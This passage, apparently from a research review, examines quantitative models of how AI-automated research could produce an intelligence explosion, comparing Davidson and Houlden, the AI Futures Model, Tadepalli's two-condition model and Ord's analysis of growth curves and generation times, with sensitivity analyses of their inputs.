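Davidson's first model concentrates on the years before full automation. Davidson and Houlden start once AI can do all of the research. They keep compute fixed and follow software one doubling at a time. To get the next doubling time, they multiply the current one by

2^(p(1/r − 1))

Here p is the number of times the pace of progress would double if AI labor suddenly doubled. Its median is 0.3, which is a parallelization penalty of 0.6 multiplied by a weight of 0.5 for labor. When r is above 1, the exponent is negative, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Software can't improve forever, so Davidson and Houlden subtract a constant from r after each doubling. They choose the constant so that r reaches zero when software reaches its limits.

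Davidson and Houlden also estimate how far software is from those limits. They assume that the first AI able to automate research takes about 10^28 operations to train. A human brain performs perhaps 10^24 in a lifetime of learning, so matching human efficiency would be a gain of about 10,000-fold, with a range from 100 to a million. They then guess how far learning could improve beyond the brain. An AI could study much more data than a person can in one lifetime, nearly all of it relevant, and its learning algorithm would not be limited by the size of a skull. The gains they list came to between 10^4 and 10^14, but they cut the top to 10^10 because some might overlap. Together, the two stages leave room for software to become between a million and 10^16 times as efficient, which equals 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent rate of tenfold a year. They call this input a massive uncertainty,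 and it is hard to see what data could narrow it soon.

The estimate of the initial speed-up is based on slightly more evidence. Five AI researchers were surveyed on how much faster progress would be with this much AI labor. Their direct answers implied that software progress would be 10 times as fast, and their answers about separate sources of improvement implied 28 times. A simple formula gave 15 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8 because weaker AI systems will probably have found many of the easy improvements already.

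With every input at its median, the first doubling takes 11 days instead of the recent three months, and the next is about 3 percent shorter. But r starts at only 1.2 and falls below 1 a sixth of the way to the limits, when effective compute has risen about 70-fold. From then on, each doubling takes longer than the last. So the median run includes a self-sustaining acceleration, but it ends after an amount of progress that would have taken less than two years at the old rate.

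We can check how much of the result comes from the feedback loop by removing the loop and assuming that the pace stays constant after the initial speed-up. Davidson and Houlden assume that half of recent AI progress came from software, so three years of total progress equals six years of software progress. Fitting that into one year takes a sixfold speed-up. In their distribution, the initial speed-up has a 60 percent chance of exceeding six. The last column of the table gives the same calculation for the other outcomes.

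| AI progress | Time it takes | Share of simulations | Share if the pace never changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years | 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years | 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years | 4 months | 12% | 0% |

The one-year results are almost exactly what the guess about the initial speed-up would give without the feedback loop. The loop makes some runs faster and others slower, and over a year these effects happen to cancel. The loop matters much more for the extreme outcomes, because the model could not produce ten years of progress in four months without it.

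Davidson and Houlden report that doubling the initial speed-up makes the whole process happen twice as fast. Fitting ten years of progress into one usually also requires software's limits to be far off and r to stay high until software gets close to them. They consider both conditions plausible but don't expect them to occur together.

Davidson and Houlden also tried two variants. In one, the company uses part of each software gain to shorten its training runs, because months of training would otherwise hold up faster research. This barely changes the results. In the other, AI's contribution builds up over five years instead of arriving all at once. The chance of three years of progress in one hardly changes, at 59 percent, but the chance of ten years in one rises from 17 to 32 percent. They say that their conclusions hold in both variants, but that is a generous reading of the second. They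 also gave the second variant a higher r and more distant limits, because it starts earlier, so its results don't isolate the effect of a gradual start.

### The AI Futures Model

Davidson and Houlden convert every kind of improvement into an equivalent number of extra AI workers. The AI Futures Project considers this unit unnatural and instead models two research skills, coding and research taste. Research taste is skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results.

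The model has three stages. In the first, which ends with the Automated Coder, the model extrapolates METR's measurements of time horizons and adds the effects of changing compute, staff and automation. A time horizon is the length of coding task that AI can complete reliably, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In the second stage, automated coding speeds up experiments while AI's research taste improves until it matches that of the best human researcher, at which point human researchers have nothing left to contribute. The third stage runs from there to superintelligence and on toward the limits of intelligence.

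| Stage | Data behind it | Main judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Automating coding | Time horizons of past models; past growth of compute and staff | How long a horizon AI needs to replace a coding staff; whether the trend will bend upward; how compute and staff will grow |
| Automating research taste | How fast AI has moved through the human range on other measures | How much the best researchers' choices are worth compared with the median researcher's; how good AI's taste will be when coding is automated |
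| Reaching superintelligence | No direct data | How taste keeps improving above the human range; how general ability follows from research ability |

Each stage of the model rests on less data than the one before, and the last two stages are the takeoff. For example, a researcher whose taste is three standard deviations above the median gets about 3.7 times as much value from each experiment. Extending the pattern to nine standard deviations gives 3.7^3, or about 50 times as much, but no such researcher has ever existed, so there is no one to check the figure against. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, thinks this is the best model of its kind but trusts it less on takeoff than on timelines.

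Whether takeoff is fast depends mainly on how quickly AI's taste improves compared with how quickly good ideas get harder to find. If taste improves faster, progress can keep accelerating with no more compute and no better coding. This happens in 38 percent of the runs with Lifland's inputs. In the median case, each doubling of the speed-up from AI would take 20 percent longer than the last if only taste were improving. Even then, takeoff doesn't have to stall, because the model also includes growth in the company's compute, which Davidson and Houlden leave out.

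With Lifland's inputs, 26 percent of the model's runs go from the Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year, and 43 percent do so in under three years. Lifland's published forecasts are higher, at 30 and 60 percent. Lifland raised the second figure mostly to account for the automation of hardware research, chip production and the wider economy, which the model leaves out. Roughly a quarter of the 60 percent therefore comes from Lifland's judgment about these feedback loops.

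A model this detailed is also hard to check. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in it. Changing one of them, which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, can move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The note, by Thomas Kwa, proposes a simpler model with eight parameters and no time horizons. The simpler model gives broadly similar dates, so Kwa concludes that the larger model's results hold up fairly well when simplified. But that conclusion covers only timelines, because Kwa left out research taste, the main cause of a fast takeoff in the larger model.

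The comparison is still useful for takeoff because the models make different assumptions about partial automation. Kwa assumes that extra work on automated tasks can't substitute at all for work on the tasks people still do. The AI Futures Project allows a little substitution between coding tasks, and Davidson's 2023 model allows much more between research tasks. The table shows the maximum gain under each assumption, calculated with Davidson's formula and assuming unlimited AI labor on the automated tasks and no other bottlenecks.

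| Model | 50% of tasks automated | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa's simpler model | 2 times the output | 10 times | 100 times |
| AI Futures Model (coding only) | 2.8 times | 32 times | 1,000 times |
| Davidson, 2023 | 8 times | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

The assumptions differ by a factor of four at 50 percent, which a good study of uplift might detect, and by a factor of 10,000 at 99 percent. The real disagreement is smaller, because compute would limit research output long before it rose a million-fold. Davidson says the evidence for his assumption is only weakly relevant, and Kwa chose his to be conservative.

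### Feedback through chips and the wider economy

Lifland adjusted for the missing loops by intuition. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, puts them into the equations. It models research as a network in which progress in one sector raises the productivity of research in others, and it includes two kinds of feedback. In the technological loop, better software helps to design better chips, which then run more AI researchers. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research.

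In this model, growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising, if the two loops together are stronger than the tendency of ideas to get harder to find, even if software research alone is not.

A simplified version shows why. The size of the AI workforce is the number of chips multiplied by the performance of each chip and by the efficiency of the software. Suppose AI does all software research and a share a of hardware research, while spending on chips stays constant. If cumulative research by AI doubles, software efficiency doubles r_software times. Hardware research gets only part of the benefit, so chip performance doubles a · r_hardware times. Because the two gains multiply, their doublings add up, and progress accelerates without outside help if

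r_software + a · r_hardware > 1

An r_software of 0.8 is too low for a software intelligence explosion. Hardware research has had much higher returns. In his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson estimated that each doubling of cumulative spending on it had produced about five doublings of computation per dollar. If AI does just 5 percent of hardware research, the combined return is 0.8 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.05, above the threshold.

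The economic loop adds to this. If AI also does 5 percent of the work in the rest of the economy, 1 percent more AI labor raises output by about 0.05 percent. If companies spend a constant share of that output on chips, the number of chips eventually rises by the same proportion, and the sum becomes 1.10. New chips can run both AI researchers and experiments, so they also ease the compute bottleneck in software research, which strengthens the loop further.

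These numbers are only illustrative, but they help explain a surprising result in the paper. In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI automates all software research but only 5 percent of tasks in other sectors. Growth still reaches a singularity within six years, meaning that the equations give infinite output.

The hardware loop is likely to be slower than the software one, because factories first have to make the new chips. *GATE* (2025), another model that connects AI research to the economy, includes the cost of quickly adding chips and other capital. A shortage of machines and buildings could also limit the economic loop. In 2023, Davidson made a wild guess that unlimited human-level AI with no additional physical capital would raise GDP only about sixfold, but make hardware research about 100 times as productive.

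Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. If people still have to do a few chip-making tasks for decades, a feedback loop that starts out strong could weaken as those tasks limit progress. The result also assumes that large numbers of AI researchers can work at once. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that standard growth models put no limit on this kind of parallel work, so doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion whether there are a thousand of them or a billion. Epoch AI still expects automated research to cause a technological explosion, but not necessarily for the usual reasons.

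### Opposite forecasts from the same returns

In Davidson and Houlden's equation, r stands for the returns to software research. If r were exactly 1 and stayed there for a long time, progress would jump when AI took over the research and then continue at a constant pace.

When the model includes the hardware loop and software's contribution is already 1, any automation of hardware research pushes the sum above the threshold, so growth accelerates instead of continuing at a constant pace. At an r of 0.8, progress slows down in the model without the hardware loop and speeds up in the model with it.

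The difference comes from whether compute can respond to AI progress. It can't be a dispute about evidence, because Davidson and Houlden worked on both papers. They kept compute fixed as a deliberately conservative simplification, which is close to the truth over a few months but a poor assumption over six years. The fixed-compute model is therefore the better starting point for forecasting the first year after automation, but the hardware loop is needed to forecast whether growth will eventually become explosive. Better estimates of r wouldn't settle which model to use for a two- or three-year forecast. It would be more useful to know how long it takes to turn an AI-designed improvement in chips into a much larger supply of compute.

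| Model | What counts as takeoff | Held fixed or set in advance | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | Time from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate 100% | The compute that human-level AI would need with 2020 algorithms; growth of human investment after the "wake-up" | Data as a separate input; delays in using AI; sudden jumps in capability |
| Davidson and Houlden | Years of earlier progress that AI compresses into one year after full automation | Compute; the recent split of progress between software and compute | Hardware research; pauses for safety or legal checks; new paradigms; the run-up to full automation, except in one variant |
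| AI Futures Model | Time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence | Future growth of the leading project's compute and human staff | Automation of hardware research, chip production and the wider economy; data as a separate bottleneck |
| Davidson and colleagues, 2026 | Growth that keeps accelerating, up to a singularity | Shares of tasks automated in the main simulation: 100% in software research, 5% elsewhere | Named levels of AI capability, such as superintelligence |

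## Finding which unknowns drive the result

Better data on some inputs would change a takeoff forecast far more than better data on others. Forecasters use sensitivity analysis to find which inputs matter most. They can change one input at a time, draw values for all of them at random, or work out how much of the variation in the results comes from each input.

The most thorough published example for takeoff is *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), by Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, an AI governance research institute. It models a software intelligence explosion with only six inputs, so readers can check much of it by hand.

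### Two conditions for an explosion

Under the standard law of research progress, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, because it means that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper therefore divides research into tasks and separates two kinds of progress:

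- Efficiency is how much research AI gets done per unit of inference compute, on tasks it can already do.
- Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.

An explosion needs both. If only efficiency improves, AI labor piles up on the automated tasks while people hold back the rest. With L human researchers and a share α of tasks automated, even unlimited AI labor can't raise research effort above

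L / (1−α)^(1/(1−σ))

Here σ describes how easily one research task can replace another, and Tadepalli assumes it is below 1. If only capability improves, the company has to spread a fixed amount of AI labor over more and more tasks, so total effort can't exceed what people and AIs supply together.

Each condition has its own return, measured against the growth of research effort, g_R:

r_E = g_ν / g_R

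r_C = k · s · g_h / ((1−σ) · g_R)

The efficiency return r_E is the familiar r, where g_ν is the growth rate of efficiency in running AI rather than training it. The capability return r_C is how many times the ceiling described above doubles each time cumulative research doubles. Progress keeps accelerating only if both returns exceed 1.

### From time horizons to automated tasks

The other symbols in r_C come from an indirect measurement. Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli infers how fast the automated share is growing from METR's time horizons. METR introduced these in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), where a model only has to complete tasks of a given length half of the time. The inference has four steps:

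1. Rank research tasks by how long they take a human expert.
2. Assume that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer.
3. Add up the working hours in the longer tasks. Their share of all hours is the share left to people.
4. Assume that, for long tasks, each doubling of the horizon divides this share by 2^k.

The best estimate of k is 1.31, so each doubling of an AI's time horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining work. In METR's set of tasks, those longer than four hours take up 74 percent of the total time, so an AI with a four-hour horizon would leave 74 percent of the work to people. At that rate, an eight-hour horizon would leave 30 percent and a 16-hour horizon 12 percent.

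The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, which gives a continuous growth rate g_h of 1.93 a year. Some of that growth came from larger training runs, which would stop growing if compute were fixed, so Tadepalli counts only the share s, about 46 percent, that came from better algorithms. With a σ of 0.61 and research staff growing 2.4-fold a year, r_C is 3.45, far above the threshold.

The weakest input in this calculation is k, because only 15 tasks with measured human times are longer than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. Fitting the curve to all tasks longer than one hour lowers k to 0.52, and each doubling of the horizon then automates only 30 percent of the remaining work. The calculation also leaves out 26 of the 31 tasks in METR's set that should take a person at least eight hours, because they have no measured time. This makes long tasks look rarer than they are,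 so the true k is probably lower than 1.31.

The horizon trend has held up better. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation tried. The horizons themselves were less certain (counting failed human attempts, for example, raised them by 28 to 47 percent), but r_C depends only on their growth.

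Equal multiples of task length may also not be equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimates how difficult tasks of each length are for AI and finds almost no increase in difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes in 2025, so the best models had probably passed through the 2-to-30-minute range in the previous two years. Some of the rapid growth since 2023 may therefore not continue. But even the slower rate for 2019 to 2025, a doubling every 196 days, gives an r_C of 2.3.

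A more direct measurement is less reassuring. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates the share of the company's AI research that AI does itself. According to Tadepalli, the company sorted the work into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each. Chan and colleagues report that in August 2026 AI completed 26 percent of the work with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier.

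The share left to people therefore fell from 99 to 74 percent. At the rate implied by the time horizons, it would have fallen to about 35 percent. Putting Anthropic's slower rate into the formula gives an r_C of about 0.96, just below the threshold. This comparison is rough, since it rests on two data points from one company, and AI may be able to do more than Anthropic lets it do with little supervision. Still, it suggests the capability condition is less certain to hold than the figure of 3.45 implies.

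### Changing one input at a time

The simplest and most common form of sensitivity analysis is to change one input and leave the others at their best estimates, according to the review *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026). The table does this for each of the six inputs in turn, using the low and high ends of the ranges in Tadepalli's paper.

| Input | Low to high | r_E | r_C |
|---|---|---|---|
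| Efficiency growth (g_ν) | 1.5- to 7.5-fold a year | 0.49 to 2.35 | 3.45 |
| Growth of research effort (g_R) | 1.9- to 3.2-fold a year | 1.44 to 0.80 | 4.6 to 2.6 |
| Growth of time horizons (g_h) | Doubling every 161 to 107 days | 1.07 | 2.8 to 4.2 |
| Share of horizon growth due to algorithms (s) | 0.31 to 0.71 | 1.07 | 2.3 to 5.3 |
| Work automated per doubling of the horizon (k) | 0.52 to 1.87 | 1.07 | 1.4 to 4.9 |
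| Substitution between tasks (σ) | 0 to 0.83 | 1.07 | 1.3 to 7.9 |

Only the first two inputs can push a return below 1. No single input brings r_C below 1.3, but r_C drops to 0.53 if k and σ are both at the low ends of their ranges, so varying one input at a time is not enough to show that the capability condition is safe.

Changing one input at a time can't reveal such joint effects. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017) explains the problem with a cube whose sides are the ranges of three inputs. Moving one input at a time from the center reaches the faces of the cube but never its corners. All the points tested lie within a ball that just touches the faces. With three inputs, the ball fills 52 percent of the cube. That share falls to 8 percent with six inputs and 0.25 percent with ten. Takeoff models can have dozens of inputs, so this method leaves nearly all possible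 combinations untested.

### Drawing all the inputs at once

A Monte Carlo simulation varies all inputs together, so it includes combinations in which several are extreme at once. Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of inputs and counted how many met both conditions.

| Return | At best estimates | Median of draws | 95% interval | Draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency, r_E | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
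| Capability, r_C | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| The lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

An explosion occurs in 49 percent of the draws. In 37 percent, only the efficiency condition fails; in 7 percent, only the capability condition fails; and in the remaining 7 percent, both fail. The median of r_C is much lower than the best estimate because the best estimates of k and σ lie toward the favorable ends of their ranges. The 3.45 figure therefore describes an optimistic case within the paper's assumptions.

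Tadepalli has more confidence in the finding that efficiency is the lower of the two returns in 80 percent of draws. This finding depends only on which return is smaller, so an error in g_R that raises or lowers both doesn't change it. It could change if the automated share is growing as slowly as Anthropic's figures suggest.

With 200,000 draws, the random error in the 49 percent figure is only about a tenth of a percentage point. More draws would reduce that error but not the main ones, which are in the ranges and the equations.

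Tadepalli's simulation also draws its inputs independently because they come from unrelated data. But two of them, s (the share of horizon growth due to algorithms) and g_ν, depend on how fast algorithms improve. *Sensitivity analysis of a galaxy formation model* (2019) warns that the usual methods can't detect correlated inputs or impossible combinations. If algorithms improved only 1.5-fold a year, Tadepalli's formula would give an s of 0.22, but the simulation combines that slow rate with values of s up to 0.71. Linking the two inputs would make the conditions hold or fail together more often, and would probably make algorithmic progress matter even more.

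Drawing the inputs at random also leaves out luck in the research itself, because in these equations the same inputs always produce the same outcome. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* instead treats the research process as random, so two companies with identical returns could have intelligence explosions at different times.

### Splitting the variance

A Monte Carlo simulation gives the spread of outcomes without showing which inputs cause it. Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, divide up the spread. For an outcome Y and an input x, the index is

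S = 1 − (average variance of Y once x is known) / (total variance of Y)

For a yes-or-no outcome that occurs in a share p of the draws, the variance is p(1−p). When p is 49 percent, the variance is about 0.25. The index for efficiency growth comes from sorting the draws into groups with nearly the same growth rate and calculating p(1−p) within each group. The average across groups is 45 percent lower than the variance across all draws, so the index is 0.45.

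None of the draws in the slowest fifth of efficiency growth produces an explosion, while 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth do. Learning the true growth rate would, on average, leave us about as uncertain about the outcome as we would be about an event with an 84 percent chance of happening.

| What researchers learn exactly | Share of variance removed |
|---|---|
| Efficiency growth | 45% |
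| Growth of research effort | 11% |
| Work automated per doubling of the horizon (k) | 2% |
| Substitution between tasks (σ) | 2% |
| Share of horizon growth due to algorithms | 1% |
| Growth of time horizons | 0% |
| Everything except efficiency growth | 24% |

The first and last rows add up to 69 percent of the variance. The other 31 percent comes from interactions between efficiency growth and the other inputs, which arise because both conditions must hold and because r_E is a ratio. For example, researchers who know that efficiency grows 2.4-fold a year can conclude little unless they also know whether research effort grows faster than that. If they knew the five inputs other than efficiency growth exactly, 76 percent of the variance would remain.

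An index depends on the range that the forecaster gives each input. The growth of time horizons gets 0 percent partly because its range covers only statistical error, not the problem that Fithian found. A low index can mean that an input is unimportant or that the forecaster was too sure of its value.

Researchers still use such methods less often than one-at-a-time tests. *sensobol* (2021), which presents software for calculating the indices, attributes this partly to a lack of skills and awareness. It also cites reluctance about the methods' "destructive honesty", since a proper analysis may show a range of outcomes too wide to be of much use for policy.

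### How the 49 percent depends on one estimate

Tadepalli's central estimate of efficiency growth is a weighted average of four published rates. The falling cost of running open models gets half the weight, and estimates from language model training, computer vision and the work of Gundlach and colleagues get a sixth each. The Gundlach estimate includes only gains that don't depend on the scale of training, which were 2.6-fold over 11 years, or about 1.1-fold a year.

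A simple approximation shows how much depends on this average. It treats r_E as log-normal, with the published median of 1.07 and 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. The logarithm of r_E then follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of ln(2.52/0.45)/3.92 = 0.44, and the chance that r_E exceeds 1 is the area under the curve to the right of zero. Changing the central estimate shifts the curve without changing its width.

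| Central estimate of efficiency growth | Yearly gain | r_E | Chance that the efficiency condition holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, gains independent of scale | 1.1-fold | 0.1 | About 0% |
| Half of Tadepalli's rate | 1.6-fold | 0.53 | 8% |
| Tadepalli's rate | 2.5-fold | 1.07 | 56% |
| Twice Tadepalli's rate | 6.3-fold | 2.14 | 96% |
| Ho's best guess for training | 10-fold | 2.7 | 99% |

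Halving the rate leaves at most an 8 percent chance of an explosion, since both conditions have to hold. Doubling it raises the chance to between 81 and 85 percent, and capability becomes the main obstacle. Both rates are within the range of serious disagreement. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a main estimate of 6-fold, which is close to the doubled rate. Like Ho's, that estimate is for training and may not apply to running AI.

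Smaller choices matter too. If we drop the estimate from Gundlach and colleagues and keep the relative weights of the other three, the chance that the efficiency condition holds rises from 56 to about 70 percent. One reason to keep the estimate is that training runs can't keep growing on a fixed stock of chips. But the simulation's 95 percent range of 1.5- to 7.5-fold a year excludes it, because the width of the distribution reflects only the error margins within each source and not the disagreement between sources.

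The 49 percent is the share of draws from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, and Tadepalli warns that it "is not the probability" of an explosion. Those ranges depend partly on judgment, since the weights of one half and one sixth are reasonable choices that weren't derived from data. Tadepalli adds that even a correct model couldn't give a precise probability from such noisy data on past AI development.

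Readers can easily miss such a warning. In a LessWrong discussion of Davidson and Houlden's paper, a commenter worried that readers would mistake "the formality of the presentation" for evidence. A result near 50 percent is especially easy to misread as a measured probability. Here it mostly reflects a central estimate that happens to fall near the threshold.

The ranking is more useful as a guide to what researchers should measure. Tadepalli concludes that the most valuable step is getting better data on efficiency growth in the leading models. Outsiders can't get this from prices alone. One set of price data shows the cost of a fixed capability falling 9- to 900-fold a year, but that drop also reflects cheaper hardware, companies' pricing decisions and the use of extra training to make models cheaper to run.

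In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's trend in pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan responded in December with Anthropic's trend. To calculate efficiency growth from these trends, researchers would also need to know how much compute was used for each model.

### Why the ranking depends on the model

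A sensitivity analysis can rank only the inputs that a model contains. In Tadepalli's ranking, σ accounts for just 2 percent of the variance, but that doesn't mean bottlenecks hardly matter. This σ describes substitution between research tasks and affects only the capability return, which is usually well above 1. The model leaves out experimental compute, as the paper acknowledges, so the ranking can't show how much the result depends on whether labor can replace that compute. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates disagree on whether it can.

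Adding the missing bottleneck could change the ranking. Suppose, for illustration, that scarce experimental compute has a 50 percent chance of ruling out an explosion, whatever the values of the other inputs. The share of draws with an explosion then falls from 49 to about 25 percent. The bottleneck alone accounts for 32 percent of the variance, while the index for efficiency growth drops from 45 to 15 percent. Efficiency growth is just as uncertain as before, but it now affects the result only in the half of the draws where compute allows an explosion.

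The ranking also depends on which outcome the forecaster chooses. Tadepalli tests whether growth would keep accelerating in the long run, so the size of the initial jump after automation doesn't affect the answer. Davidson and Houlden forecast how much progress happens within a year, which depends heavily on that jump. Tadepalli's model also has no separate input for superhuman research taste, which is central to the AI Futures Model, because doing a task better than any human counts only as greater efficiency. A ranking of what decides whether an explosion ever happens is therefore a poor basis for the research priorities of a government that wants to know how much warning it would get.

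## Checking whether the model has the right form

Sensitivity analysis ranks a model's inputs but assumes that its equations are correct. If the equations are wrong, a more precise value of r makes the forecast narrower without making it more accurate. This is a serious problem for takeoff models because forecasters estimate r from past progress and then apply it to levels of capability that no AI has reached. Several equations can fit the same past data and still produce very different forecasts.

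Ord, who works at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, has studied which conclusions about an intelligence explosion depend on the equation behind them.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

The standard law is a power law once AI does all the research. Under a power law, any growth faster than exponential leads to a vertical asymptote, a date by which A exceeds every finite value.

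Ord replaces the power with an arbitrary function, so that dA/dt = f(A). Growth is faster than exponential if f(A)/A rises without limit. To find out whether A becomes infinite at a finite date, we add up the time that each small step upward takes. A step of size dA takes dA/f(A), so

time to infinity = ∫ dA/f(A), from the current value of A upward

If this total is finite, the curve has an asymptote. If it is infinite, A keeps growing forever but is finite on every date.

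If A grows at the rate A · log A, it grows faster than exponentially but does not reach infinity in finite time. Its proportional growth rate is log A, which rises without limit as A grows. The time A takes to reach a given level is found by integrating 1/(A · log A), which gives log(log A), and this also rises without limit. Log A grows exponentially, so A grows doubly exponentially.

| Rate of improvement, f(A) | Growth of A | Infinite at a finite date? |
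|---|---|---|
| √A | With the square of time | No |
| A | Exponential | No |
| A · log A | Doubly exponential | No |
| A · (log A)² | Faster than any power law | Yes |
| A^1.001 | Hyperbolic | Yes |

The last column doesn't show which process is faster in practice. A · log A is larger than A^1.001 from A = 3 until A has nearly 4,000 digits.

Ord suggests that A · log A could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity is proportional to log A, because they learn from each other's results. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this form because it avoids an infinite result. But Ord admits that with a little duplicated work or a slight rise in research difficulty, the total would no longer be A · log A. By itself, this possibility would be of only mathematical interest.

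### The time each round takes

The case against an asymptote gets stronger once we include the generation time, which is how long it takes to get from one AI system to the better system it helps to build. The standard equations leave this out. In them, every small improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next one, but in practice a company often has to train a new model first.

If every round takes the same time, AI can complete only a finite number of rounds before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount to A, so A can't become infinite by then. An equation that produces an asymptote in continuous time may produce only doubly exponential growth in rounds of fixed length.

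An asymptote therefore requires the generation time to shrink quickly toward zero. Ord illustrates this with a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI doubles the speed of computers and so halves the time to the next doubling. The doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, so infinitely many of them fit into four years. If no doubling can take less than three months, computers are 32 times as fast after four years instead of infinitely fast, and their speed then doubles every three months.

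Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on also shrink toward zero, but too slowly to produce an asymptote, because their sum has no limit. If the rounds shrink fast enough, even small gains can produce an asymptote, as long as the gains add up without limit.

Generation time, the time each round of improvement takes, is easy to confuse with doubling time. If each round brings a larger jump than the last, the doubling time can fall toward zero while every round still takes four months. In the earlier example with r = 2, the second 1,000-fold gain took 12 days. A company that needs three months to train a model could not make that gain in 12 days through a series of new models.

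Some rounds are much shorter than others. Ord's examples range from seconds for an AI that rewrites the software around itself to decades for a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* similarly puts the shortest delays in software and the longest in chip production, which requires new factories. But the fastest loops change only a small part of the system, so Ord expects them to run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model stays the same. The survey *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) adds that a large gain in one round may not shorten the next, partly because checking a new system can require more resources.

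### How much retraining slows the loop

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025), a research note by Davidson, estimates how much this delay slows acceleration. Suppose software must double five times before the pace of software research doubles. To double the pace of the whole loop, the company must also halve its training time, which requires a sixth doubling. Acceleration then takes only about 20 percent longer. In a much more explosive case, where one doubling would otherwise be enough, the company needs two.

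That calculation assumes that companies have already been shortening their training runs as research sped up. A simple simulation in the same note drops this assumption. It starts with software progress about ten times as fast as in early 2025 and calculates how long it takes for capabilities to become infinite.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace of research | No retraining | First training run of 30 days | First training run of 100 days |
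|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Davidson concludes that retraining slows the acceleration without stopping it. This conclusion depends on the model's assumption that training runs can keep getting shorter. If they can't, progress ends up growing at a constant rate. The simulation also leaves out improvements that don't require a new model, such as better tools or cheaper inference, and these could make the early months faster than the table shows.

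Ord proposes that governments require the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and gets rewarded for success. This would be useful because a company can measure the length of a training run far more easily than r.

### A faster exponential, then a plateau

If the generation time has a minimum and each round improves AI by a constant percentage, Ord expects an explosion to go through four phases:

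1. Human researchers drive progress, and capability grows exponentially.
2. AI takes over more of the research and shortens each round, so the growth rate itself rises.
3. The rounds can't get any shorter. Growth is exponential again, but at a much higher rate.
4. AI approaches a ceiling, and progress levels off.

Only the second phase is faster than exponential. A forecaster who measured progress during that phase might fit a curve with an asymptote, even though growth was about to settle at a constant rate.

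The ceiling could be well below the highest intelligence that is physically possible, because AI might run out of useful training data or reach the limits of neural networks or silicon chips. As Ord notes, diminishing returns in the standard law slow progress but never stop it, so Davidson and Houlden had to add a ceiling separately.

The third phase could still be very fast. If AI progress became ten times as fast as before and then stopped accelerating, each year would bring a decade of progress at the earlier pace. Calling that an explosion or not would have little effect on how much time people had to respond.

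### What a measurement at one point can show

The usual test for self-sustaining acceleration is whether a 1 percent rise in A raises the rate of improvement by more than 1 percent, which means an elasticity above 1. Passing this test at one level of A doesn't prove that an asymptote is coming, because that depends on the whole curve. If the rate of improvement is A · log A, for example, the elasticity is 1 + 1/log A, which is 1.14 when A is 1,000 and 1.07 when A is a million. The elasticity is above 1 at every level, but A doesn't become infinite in finite time.

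An elasticity below 1 doesn't rule out an explosion either. Suppose f(A) = √A + A²/1,000,000. At A = 1, the elasticity is almost exactly 0.5, which suggests that growth will fizzle out. But once A passes 10,000, the second term is larger, and A goes to infinity. Something similar could happen if AI learned to do a task that had been holding back the rest of the research.

Rising growth rates are also ambiguous. If an AI system improved by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after, a power law would suggest that A would soon become infinite. But if the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points each month, A would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and would never become infinite.

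Ord still counts a measured elasticity above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion. Knowing whether the elasticity is rising and how far the generation time can fall would be more informative. Cunningham and colleagues, whose calibration puts today's loop below the threshold, agree that elasticities can change. They define self-sustaining acceleration as a condition that can hold at one time and later stop holding.

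### When a measure becomes infinite but ability doesn't

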